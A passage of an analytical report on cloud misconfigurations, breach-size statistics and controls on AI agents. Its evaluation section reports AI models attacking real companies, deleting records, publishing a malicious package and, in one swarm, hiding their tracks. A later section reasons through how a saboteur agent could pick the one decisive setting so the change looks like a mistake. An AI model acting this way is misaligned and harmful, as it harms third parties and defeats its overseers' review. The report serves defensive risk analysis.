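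Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested how much security instructions in the prompt affect the results. They gave seven models 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud and checked the valid files with a strict scanner and a more lenient one. When the prompt did not mention security, nothing from the three commercial models passed the strict scanner, and only 11 of 381 files passed the lenient one. With detailed security instructions, 92.5% of the files from Claude Opus 4 passed the lenient scanner and 23.1% passed the strict one. GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed instructions than with basic ones, and the four smaller open models hardly improved.

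These pass rates make the models look worse than they are in one respect, because a file failed the strict scanner if it broke any rule, however minor. But they are also generous, because the detailed instructions named the checks that the scanners would run. Vargas and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks.

Both studies tested cloud templates rather than database rules. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is closer to the Lovable and Moltbook cases. The researchers audited 200 live applications that people had built with Lovable or with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI had written at least 90% of each application. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports, which the researchers reduced to 1,186 vulnerabilities by removing duplicates and checking the rest, partly by hand. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of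 the applications and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high.

Faulty access control was among the most common types of vulnerability, but the count also includes ordinary bugs, such as forms that run a visitor's text as a command. The study has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it shows that these applications are often insecure but not that AI made them less secure. Better prompts and a security-focused setup for the agent reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

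### One cause, many small losses

One kind of omission exposed everything in Moltbook, a single application. None of the 170 Lovable sites is known to have lost anything comparable. If each had as many users as Linkable, they exposed about 85,000 people in total, far fewer than the 2.15 million in Toyota's case. The omission was probably a fairly low-stakes mistake for the owner of any one of these sites.

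The losses were not independent, however, which raises the risk of many happening at once. Suppose 1,000 applications each have a 1% chance of an open database. On average, ten will be open, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost never exceed 30, but if they all depend on one tendency of one tool, there could be a 1% chance that all 1,000 are open at once. Shared errors also help attackers, because a script that works on one site works on the others. Palmer and Low wrote such a script and ran it on 1,645 sites in a day.

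A popular tool also makes many decisions before anyone can correct it. According to Deng and colleagues, Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. At that rate, a delay of 69 days would cover 6.9 million applications. If each could lose at most $100, the maximum loss before correction, ρk, would be $690 million. The real loss would be far smaller, since most applications never go live and most of those that do may be properly configured. The bound is large here because of the number of decisions, k, whereas at Capital One it was large because of the maximum loss from a single decision, ρ.

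Random checks work well against an error this common. If 10.3% of applications have the gap, a random sample of 50 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

A shared cause can also be fixed in one place. In its review of 2025, Supabase (2026) said that tables made through its website now have row-level security on by default, and that it emails owners about tables without it. Tables made by other tools could still lack row-level security, and Moltbook's exposure came less than four weeks after that review. In April Supabase (2026) announced a stronger change, under which the public key can no longer reach new tables until someone explicitly grants access. This became the default for new projects from 30 May and is due to reach existing ones on 30 October. The company explained that people used to review each new table, but that agents now create many tables without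 anyone checking.

This should prevent a lot of accidental exposure, though it does not close tables that are already open. It may also protect less against an agent's mistakes than against a person's forgetfulness. When access is missing, the database returns an error containing the exact command to grant it, so that an agent can correct itself. An agent that runs the command but forgets row-level security opens the table again.

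### Why the setting does not reveal the intent

The Lovable and Moltbook exposures were errors, and nothing in either case suggests that an AI system left a database open on purpose. Deng and colleagues trace the vulnerabilities in their sample to defects in the agents' memory, knowledge and objectives, such as not knowing a security rule. These defects are enough to explain a missing line in a database file.

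But a hostile agent could leave out the same line, and the file would look identical. In the two-by-two table of threats, this is the hard case, where one innocent-looking action may cause serious harm. Reviewers may not even agree that the setting matters. Shaw had three cloud-security practitioners rate whether his tasks posed a meaningful security decision, and their agreement was barely better than chance.

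Evidence about intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's logs or a pattern across many applications. Palmer found the same gap on customers' sites, a marketing site and Lovable's own showcase, which suggests that the tool routinely left the rule out. A rule missing only from tables with payment details would have been much more suspicious. Moltbook's tables of votes and follows were as open as its table of tokens, which also looks like carelessness. But a saboteur who wanted only the tokens could have left every table open to give that impression.

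## Misconfigured AI evaluations, 2026: test environments connected to real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to run on closed networks of invented companies, but the test machines had a working internet connection. In a few runs, the models found real companies online and attacked them.

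This misconfiguration let an AI model reach real systems outside its test environment, whereas the ones at Capital One and Moltbook let outsiders in. The test machines held only invented data, so a reviewer checking what the setting exposed would have found nothing worth protecting.

### The break-ins

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these exercises, the tester hides secret information on another machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers run them before a release to measure how well a model can hack, so they switch off the filters that would normally block such attempts.

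Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most damaging. The invented company in the exercise happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a post of 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned in July.

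In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model meant it for the exercise's fictional company, but anyone could download it for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI's security software removed the package. Anthropic did not identify the owners of the other 14 systems, so the count of three affected organisations may be too low.

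An internal research model broke into an application belonging to a third company. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

### Who left the connection open

The misconfiguration gave the test machines internet access, although Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no such access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, and says neither company knew the connection was open.

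Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the access was unintentional. It adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. One company may have treated the connection as part of the exercise while the other assumed it was off. This is a guess, since neither company has published a history of the setting.

Responsibility is hard to assign because Irregular built the environment, but Anthropic wrote the prompt and did not check that it was true. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible but does not establish who made the mistake.

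The wording of the prompt made the mistake more dangerous. A model that believes it has no internet access has reason to think any website it reaches is fake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left the connection open.

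### At least six months unnoticed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests two days later. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. The two it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

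In July Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, but its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had lasted at least six months.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its intended target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but had no way to leave. It then broke into a third party's machine, where it viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

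Harmful runs were very rare. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at under one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the problems usually started hundreds of steps into a run. But an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a series of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of including at least one attack on a real system.

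Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not said how large the sample was. A random 2% sample would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs. Checking the setting directly, by trying once to open an outside web page from a test machine, would have revealed the error on the first day.

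The transcripts were also unusually hard to judge. Breaking into a company's database is normally strong evidence of bad intent, but in a hacking exercise it is the assigned task. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most legitimate actions in its tests as suspicious, so an attack on the wrong target does not stand out.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

In early August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another organisation's systems during a test by Irregular. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the tester, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI had also had incidents in Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face attack. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular attributed the Anthropic, OpenAI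 and Meta cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients.

In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

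The total number of victims is still unclear. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting only the exercise with the unlucky company name, which it says involved several customers. If so, models from more than one developer may have attacked the same real company, and adding up the developers' figures would count that company more than once.

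The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" and of making several break-ins sound like one. Irregular has not published a total number of break-ins.

Constantin argues that the incidents came from one misconfigured test environment, so they are evidence about how laboratories manage a supplier rather than about what models can do. This fairly corrects the impression that four separate safety systems failed at once. As with Lovable's databases, one supplier's mistake affected many customers. But the mistake can't explain why an open connection led to break-ins, because most machines with an open connection never attack anyone.

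### The same setting around a weaker model

Internet access is an ordinary computer setting, and almost every office machine needs it. If Irregular had left the connection open on an idle machine, nothing would have used it to attack a company.

A weak model would probably have done little more than find the real website, try something that didn't work and give up. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that loses track of its task after a few minutes can't sustain an attack for that long. By 2026 the necessary skill was no longer unusual. Irregular says that the company targeted because of its name lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily exploit it.

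The instructions also mattered. If the testers had asked the same model to summarise documents on the same machine, it would have had little reason to break into anyone's database. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The maximum harm of one decision, ρ, therefore depends on which model runs behind the boundary and on its task. Suppose a testing firm leaves a connection open in 2025 and runs weak models behind it for a year without trouble. In 2026 it loads a much stronger model for a routine test. As with Change Healthcare's old server, a review of recent edits would miss the old error, which can now lead to a break-in at a company unrelated to the test.

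The open connection was also decisive because there were few other safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had good reason to switch off the usual filters, since a test with them on would partly measure the filters, but this left nothing to stop an attack if the environment was misconfigured. Anthropic later tested the filters from a released model, Claude Fable 5, on the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

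Not every such error led to harm. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models and found various misconfigurations that the models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

### How much the models' behaviour explains

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. Claude had often reasoned that the websites it found were part of the simulation, and the company took that reasoning at face value. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models pursued the task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real.

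Anthropic tested this by rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it carried on in most reruns.

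Anthropic also built an exercise that imitated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. These figures may not predict behaviour on the real internet, because before doing any harm the models wrote that their environment was simulated, and this time that was correct.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a related incident on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The access was deliberate rather than a misconfiguration, so checking the setting would not have prevented the harm.

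Anthropic still believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with its criticism of the models, because a closed connection would have kept even a reckless model away from real companies, and a more careful model might have stopped at the first sign that a company was real. Anthropic's revised account is more believable than its first in one respect, because the company would have been more comfortable blaming a supplier's setting than criticising its own models.

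### The Hugging Face attack

Fortune (2026) reports that the models in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Because that vulnerability was a software bug rather than a misconfiguration, a single wrong setting does not explain the incident.

The number of agents also differed greatly. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that separate investigations by METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents had acted as a coordinated swarm and often tried to cover their tracks. METR had access to only some of the company's data. Anthropic says that each of its own incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, with no attempt to hide evidence.

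The unknown vulnerability explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated or hid what they were doing. Other settings, such as tighter limits on communication between agents, might have reduced the damage, though this is speculation.

The 700 agents should have been easier to notice because there were so many. A random 2% check would include 14 of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the check would have limited the harm only if someone had done it during the attack.

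### Repairs and outside scrutiny

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosure and has since resumed them under new rules. By default, testers should now block internet access and verify the block before every evaluation. They should also run a live monitor that ends a run if the model goes beyond its permitted targets, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the exercise. Irregular disabled the exercise whose invented company name matched a real web address. It plans to check invented names before each run, since someone may register a matching address at any time.

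Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint. Anthropic has not publicly named the organisations its models attacked.

Almost everything known about the misconfigured tests comes from the companies responsible for them. Irregular's account agrees with Anthropic's about the open connection, but Irregular built the exercises and has a reputation to protect. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check the company's description of that incident.

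METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received access to internal systems and that METR could publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerned the use of AI to speed up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins. METR does not appear to have published findings from that inquiry by December 2026, so there is still no independent account of how the connection came to be open or whether anyone at either company knew.

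## What made one change decisive

Misconfigurations at Capital One and Change Healthcare led to enormous losses, while Toyota's left customer data exposed for almost ten years with no known misuse. Six factors explain much of the difference: what the setting opened, which other protections remained, whether outsiders could find the opening before the owner fixed it, whether anyone could undo the harm, how many systems shared the setting, and whether the setting looked like a fault.

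| Case | What did the setting open? | Which other protections remained? | How soon could outsiders find it, and how long did repair take? | Could anyone undo the harm? | How many systems shared it? | Did it look like a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | A role that could read customer files | None that stopped the copying, but tokens hid most Social Security numbers | Date of the error unknown; 117 days from theft to tip-off | No | One firewall, but at least 200 organisations had made a similar mistake | No |
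| Deep Root | Files on 198 million voters | None | Found after about 11 days, closed two days later | Not if someone kept a copy | One bucket | No |
| Toyota | Data on 2.15 million customers | None known | No known visitor in almost ten years | No known harm | One cloud system | No |
| Microsoft | 38 terabytes, which visitors could also change | None for anyone with the link | Reported after almost three years, closed in two days | No known harm | One storage account | No |
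| Change Healthcare | A login page that accepted a stolen password | Several, all too weak | Nine days from first login to discovery | The outage slowly, the theft not at all | One server, but much of US health care relied on the company | Only to someone who tested the page |
| Lovable | User data on 170 websites | None for the exposed tables | A script checked 1,645 sites in a day; some gaps lasted over two months | Not if someone kept a copy | 170 sites from one tool | No |
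| Moltbook | 1.5 million login tokens and private messages | None | Found in minutes, closed within three hours of the report | Tokens are replaceable, private messages are not | Many tables in one database | No |
| AI evaluations | The internet, and through it other companies' systems | Almost none on the testers' side | Unnoticed for at least six months | Only partly | Tests for four developers | No |

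### Features that recur and cases that break the pattern

In six of the eight cases, no other protection could stop whoever found the opening. All eight systems seemed to work normally, which helps explain why several of the wrong settings lasted so long. But harmless wrong settings go unnoticed for the same reason, so this doesn't explain why these ones did harm.

The table contains only cases that became public, so it needs a comparison with misconfigurations that did less damage. Thompson also got credentials from companies that had much the same firewall mistake as Capital One, but took no data from them. The data their roles could access probably distinguishes these companies from Capital One better than any difference in firewall settings.

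The chance of discovery can matter just as much, as it did for the decoy buckets that differed only in their names.

The Change Healthcare breach is an exception because the attackers still had to get past other protections after logging in. The missing login check was decisive only because those protections were weak.

The evaluation machines are an exception for a different reason, because the harm came from what the model could reach outside the machines rather than from what outsiders could access on them.

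The answers for Toyota are nearly as bad as those for Deep Root, and no misuse is known in either case. Perhaps nobody found Toyota's data, or nobody thought it worth using. Someone may have copied it without leaving a trace. The answers to most of the questions can be bad even when a setting does no harm, so they indicate how much the owner is relying on luck.

### From the six answers to ρ and k

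The maximum expected harm from one decision, ρ, cannot exceed the harm made possible by what the setting exposed. Remaining protections lower ρ by making that harm less likely. Suppose a theft of a shop's invoices would cost $2 million, and a second protection fails one time in 100. Weakening the first protection then adds at most $20,000 in expected losses.

Layering protections works only if they fail independently. Two independent protections that each fail one time in 100 will both fail about one time in 10,000, but if the same stolen administrator's password defeats both, the rate rises back towards one in 100. Change Healthcare's main systems and backups failed together in much this way.

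Sharing can increase either the harm from a single decision, ρ, or the number of harmful decisions. A role that many servers share raises ρ because one edit affects them all. A tool that repeats a mistake in separate databases, as Lovable's did, makes many smaller decisions whose losses can add up during the correction delay, k.

Whether the setting looks like a fault mostly affects k, since people repair what they notice. Discovery is only part of the delay, because someone also has to trace the problem to the setting, correct it, and change whatever produced it. Moltbook's quick repair did not protect the next application with the same gap, and Supabase changed its default for new projects 14 months after Palmer first wrote to Lovable.

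Even discovering a breach can take a long time. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, looked at US breaches added to a public database in the second half of 2012. Half were added within 49 days of happening, but one in ten was added more than 570 days afterward. They found no clear relationship between a breach's size and the delay, so an owner can't assume that a very large breach will come to light quickly.

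Reporting may also have slowed since then. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) estimates that, for California breaches that affected at least 500 people, the share reported in the first quarter fell from 28% to 12% between 2017 and 2021. About 83% were still reported within a year. These figures overstate the time to discovery because they include the time companies took to report a breach after discovering it, but they leave out breaches that nobody discovered.

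Shortening the delay before correction helps a great deal when each decision can do only a little harm. At 50 edits a week, Capital One's 117-day delay would cover about 840 edits. If each edit could cost at most $1,000, the owner could lose up to about $840,000 before correcting the agent. If the owner could correct the agent after every edit, that limit would fall to $1,000.

If one edit can cause a $270 million loss at once, reducing k to one still leaves that loss possible. Even an hourly check might have come too late to protect Capital One's files. Fast checks matter more when the harm takes time to arrive, as with a public bucket that strangers haven't found yet.

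### Why the average breach is a poor guide

The harm from data breaches has a heavy tail, which means that a few very large breaches account for a large share of the total. Human height does not have a heavy tail, so adding the tallest person in the country to a group of 780 people would barely change their average height.

Suppose instead that 781 companies suffer breaches. Of these, 625 lose 100 records each, 125 lose 1,000, 25 lose 10,000, five lose 100,000 and one loses a million. The companies lose about 1.94 million records in total, more than half of them in the largest breach. The median loss is 100 records, but the average is about 2,480. Without the largest breach, the average would be about 1,200.

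A security team that studied 50 of these breaches, chosen at random, would have only a 6% chance of including the largest, so it would usually underestimate the average badly. Studying more breaches wouldn't give a stable average either. If there were five times as many companies and the same pattern held, there would be one breach of 10 million records, and the average would double to about 5,040.

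In this example, each tenfold increase in size makes a breach five times rarer. A distribution with a constant ratio is called a power law, or Pareto distribution. The chance that a breach is larger than x is (x/u)^−α, where u is the smallest size the formula covers and α is the tail exponent. The ratio of five corresponds to an α of about 0.7. A lower α means a heavier tail, and if α is 0.37, a breach ten times as large is only about 2.3 times rarer. When α is one or less and size has no upper limit, the average does not converge, however many cases someone collects.

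### What researchers have found about breach sizes

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per event and described the pattern as exceptionally stable.

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) covers 2,253 US breaches of known size from 2005 to 2015. The median was 383 records for negligent breaches, such as lost laptops and accidental publication, and 3,141 for malicious ones. A breach caused by misconfiguration counts as negligent if a company accidentally publishes a file, but as malicious if an outsider exploits a wrong setting, as Thompson did. Neither median is therefore the typical size of a breach caused by misconfiguration.

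Edwards and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fitted the sizes best overall. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but each further tenfold increase in size reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so the average is finite.

One study found no upward trend in either the size or the number of breaches. The huge year-to-year increases in industry reports can occur by chance because the distribution of breach sizes has a heavy tail. In simulations with no underlying trend, the total number of exposed records rose by 282% or more in about one year in six.

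Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two databases to study 619 breaches worldwide of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to April 2015. Breaches of this size were under 10% of all events but accounted for over 99% of the exposed records. A truncated Pareto distribution (a power law with a maximum size) fitted their sizes well. Its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means that very large breaches came to make up a much greater share of this group.

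### Where the studies disagree

The disagreement about the shape of the distribution of breach sizes has mostly faded. Edwards and colleagues point out that the tail of their log-normal curve looks the same as the power law that Maillart and Sornette found. Wheatley and colleagues could not statistically distinguish a log-normal from a truncated Pareto distribution in their 2019 analysis of recent hacks. The choice still matters for predicting a breach larger than any so far, because the two curves may fit past breaches similarly but give different predictions for larger ones.

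The disagreement about the trend comes partly from mixing different kinds of breach. The 2019 analysis covers 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records. Hacks of that size became 8% more frequent each year, and hacks of more than a million records became 19% more frequent. Other kinds of breach, including accidental disclosures, stayed roughly the same. Edwards and colleagues grouped hacking with insider theft and payment card fraud, which could have hidden a trend in hacking alone. Their data also ended two years earlier. In both studies, accidental exposures did not appear to be getting larger.

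The largest possible breach is much harder to estimate. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues put it at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. They warned that the limit might not hold for internet giants, and it didn't. The data for the 2019 paper included one breach of three billion records, 15 times the estimated maximum and more than a fifth of all the records in the dataset. Past breaches are therefore weak evidence about ρ for an entire industry. An individual company can estimate its own maximum more reliably, because a breach can't expose more records than the company holds.

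### From records to money

Records are also an imperfect measure of harm. The 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues cites two estimates of how costs grow with the number of records. A breach with ten times as many records costs almost six times as much under one estimate and only about twice as much under the other. Costs therefore vary less widely than record counts.

Financial losses still have a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, so a loss ten times as large is only four or five times rarer.

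The newest evidence comes from insurance. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Only four, including the attack on Change Healthcare, cost $1 billion or more. The paper found it plausible that event sizes follow a power law, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times rarer. At that rate, each tenfold size band contributes about 1.4 to 2 times as much to total losses as the band below it.

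Henderson and colleagues measured size mainly by the number of victims, because insurance payments are capped and don't show the full loss. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would happen about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which is a long extrapolation from five years of claims. Their method also leaves out breaches at a single company, however large, so they can't use it to estimate how often a breach like Capital One's will happen.

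Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) also covers single companies. It used public reports from 2008 to 2024 and found that the median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million, while extreme losses rose fivefold to $32 million. The ratio of extreme to median losses therefore fell from about 34 to about 11. This is a reason not to assume that the relative gap between ordinary and extreme losses is always widening, though it is consistent with a heavy tail, because the largest losses can be far above $32 million.

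Small breaches may also account for a larger share of the money lost than of the records lost. Wheatley and colleagues roughly estimated in 2019 that US breaches of under 100,000 records cost a total of $42 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for larger ones. The estimate depends on two generous assumptions, an average of 10,000 records per breach and $150 per record. If it is even roughly right, reducing ordinary mistakes is worth a lot. Edwards and colleagues likewise suggest that policymakers might do better to focus on small, near-certain breaches than on the rare ones that make headlines. This is reasonable for a country that can absorb each loss, but a company that couldn't survive its worst breach has to prevent that one first.

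### Famous breaches are a biased sample

People study the Capital One breach because its loss was so large, and a similar firewall error that exposed an empty bucket would not have become a case study. Henderson and colleagues call the loss one of the largest known cyber losses at a single company, and say it probably used up $400 million of insurance.

Suppose companies make 10,000 misconfigurations, of which ten do grave harm. If all ten become public but only one in 100 of the others does, the public will hear of about 110 cases, about 9% of them grave. The true share is 0.1%, so someone who relied on the news would overestimate the chance that a misconfiguration does grave harm by a factor of about 90.

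The breach databases have a milder version of this problem. Edwards and colleagues suggest that large breaches may be more likely to be reported because they are easier to notice and more likely to fall under disclosure laws. The Cyentia figures come partly from lawsuits and company filings, which usually follow a serious loss, so the true median is probably lower.

Many reported breaches also have no known size. Almost 40% of the events in the 2015 study lacked a record count, and *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found 13,808 such US incidents over 13 years. If these were mostly small, the published distributions exaggerate the size of the typical breach. But some could have been very large, and a company that kept no logs may never learn that someone copied its files. The bias therefore probably makes grave harm look more common than it is, although any very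 large breaches missing from the data would have the opposite effect.

None of the databases counts every wrong setting, including the harmless ones, so they can't show what share cause grave harm. Thompson's victims give a rough idea of that share for one type of error. Of at least 200 victims, only one is known to have lost tens of millions of people's records.

Near misses would help fill the gap. In a 2019 paper, Wheatley and colleagues recommend recording cases in which data was open but by chance nobody exploited it. They compare these to Fukushima Daini, a nuclear plant that survived the 2011 tsunami with one outside power line intact, while the neighbouring Daiichi plant lost all power. They ask whether Daini was better or just lucky, and the same question applies to Toyota.

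How cases are selected affects estimates of how often a misconfiguration is grave much more than estimates of how grave it can be. Since ρ is a maximum, one real case is enough to show that a single change can cost $270 million at a bank with 100 million customers' records. That figure would not apply to a small shop.

### Random errors and deliberate choices

Accidents understate the risk of sabotage. Suppose an agent can edit 1,000 settings, and exactly one of them is decisive. An error in a random setting has a 0.1% chance of hitting the decisive one. With 100 separate errors, the chance of at least one hit is about 9.5%, and it would take 693 errors to make a hit more likely than not. A saboteur who knows which setting matters needs one edit and will almost certainly choose the right one.

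If the decisive setting could cost $270 million and each of the others $1,000, the expected cost of a random error is about $271,000. A saboteur who deliberately chose the decisive setting could cause a loss about 1,000 times as large. An owner who based the security budget on past honest mistakes would be badly unprepared for that loss, even ignoring the damage a saboteur could do by combining several small changes.

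Real errors are not perfectly random. People may take more care with important settings, which would make serious errors rarer, but they may also edit the busiest systems most often, which would make serious errors more common. Attackers such as Thompson choose their targets even when the owners' errors are accidental.

A saboteur agent first has to know what data exists, which roles can read it and which other protections still work. If only one of 1,000 settings is decisive and the agent can narrow them down to 20 candidates, one edit has a 5% chance of changing the decisive setting, 50 times the chance of a random error. Changing all 20 would be certain to include it but would be much easier to notice. The need for knowledge is a weak limit on an agent that manages the whole account, because its job may require it to read every role and list every bucket.

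Permissions are a firmer limit than knowledge. An agent that knows which setting is decisive still cannot change it if its role does not allow the edit, unless the agent can give itself more permissions. An independent protection behind the setting also helps, because one edit is then no longer enough to cause harm. A reviewer who checks the change before it takes effect can stop it without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

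The saboteur also needs someone to exploit the weakness. Making the right bucket public does no harm until a stranger finds it, which may take weeks. An agent that can contact an outsider, or send the data out itself, does not have to wait. Restricting the agent's communications can therefore reduce the harm even if the agent makes the bucket public, though this helps less with a famous company's bucket, which strangers are likely to find sooner.

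Dishonest employees are the closest human comparison, since they often have both knowledge and access. In the US breaches that Wheatley and colleagues analysed in 2019, insiders accounted for under 1% of the stolen or exposed records, compared with about 17% for accidental disclosure. So people who have the opportunity to do great harm don't necessarily take it often. Most employees are honest, and a thief may want a list to sell rather than to do as much damage as possible. The figures may miss some sabotage, because investigators could easily record a breach as a hack or an accident when an employee had secretly weakened a setting for an outside accomplice.

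No case in the table shows an AI system deliberately weakening a setting to cause harm. The closest is the January incident, in which a Claude model changed settings on a stranger's machine, but the model had already broken in and was still pursuing its exercise. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such sabotage has never happened, because a deliberate misconfiguration can look identical to a mistake.

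## Deciding in advance which changes need stricter checks

An owner can sort edits by how much harm each makes possible, even if they can't tell a malicious edit from a careless one. The system either refuses the few that could be decisive or holds them for approval. The rest take effect at once, and someone reviews a sample later.

If the changes are sorted correctly, the second group is low-stakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, requiring approval for the one $270 million change would bring the possible loss before correction back down to $50,000.

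Changes have to be sorted before anyone knows their outcomes, and the sorting has to be practical to apply to every edit. Amazon has automated part of this sorting for storage buckets since 2018.

### Safer defaults

New Amazon S3 storage buckets have always been private, but for years a single wrong permission could make one public. In 2018 AWS added a second setting, Block Public Access, which overrides the permissions. The launch announcement, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, describes four options. Two cover access control lists, an older way of granting access to buckets and individual files, and two cover bucket policies, which list who may do what. In each pair, one option makes AWS reject new public permissions, and the other overrides existing ones.

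An owner can turn on these options for a whole account, and nobody can then override them from the settings of a single bucket. An agent with permission to edit the invoice bucket but not the account's settings therefore can't make the invoices public. Someone with both permissions now has to make two changes to open the bucket, and people rarely turn off Block Public Access by accident because its name makes its purpose clear.

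At first the protection was on by default only for buckets created through Amazon's website. Buckets created with scripts and infrastructure-as-code tools did not get the same default until April 2023, according to InfoQ (2022). The later change matters more for AI agents, which usually work through such tools. AWS (2022) said in advance that the few applications needing public buckets would have to configure them deliberately.

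The other safer default concerns the metadata service, from which Thompson got the credentials of Capital One's firewall. The original version answers any simple request from the machine. Version 2, which AWS released in 2019, requires a program to get a token first and send it in an extra header with each request. An outsider who can only make a server fetch a web address usually can't make it add headers, so the request fails. Version 2 gives little protection against an attacker who can run commands on the server, because those commands can get a token too.

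Companies were slow to require version 2. *State of Cloud Security*, a yearly study by the monitoring software company Datadog, found that 7% of servers rented from Amazon enforced it in 2022 and 21% in 2023. Datadog put the share at under half in 2024, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) put it at half. The figures cover only Datadog's customers, who may be more careful than most.

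The delay occurred partly because new servers accepted both versions by default and some older programs did not work with version 2, as Datadog explained in a follow-up to its first study. Each customer had to switch the protection on, and it took six years to reach half of the servers in Datadog's sample. Azure and Google Cloud enforce similar protections by default.

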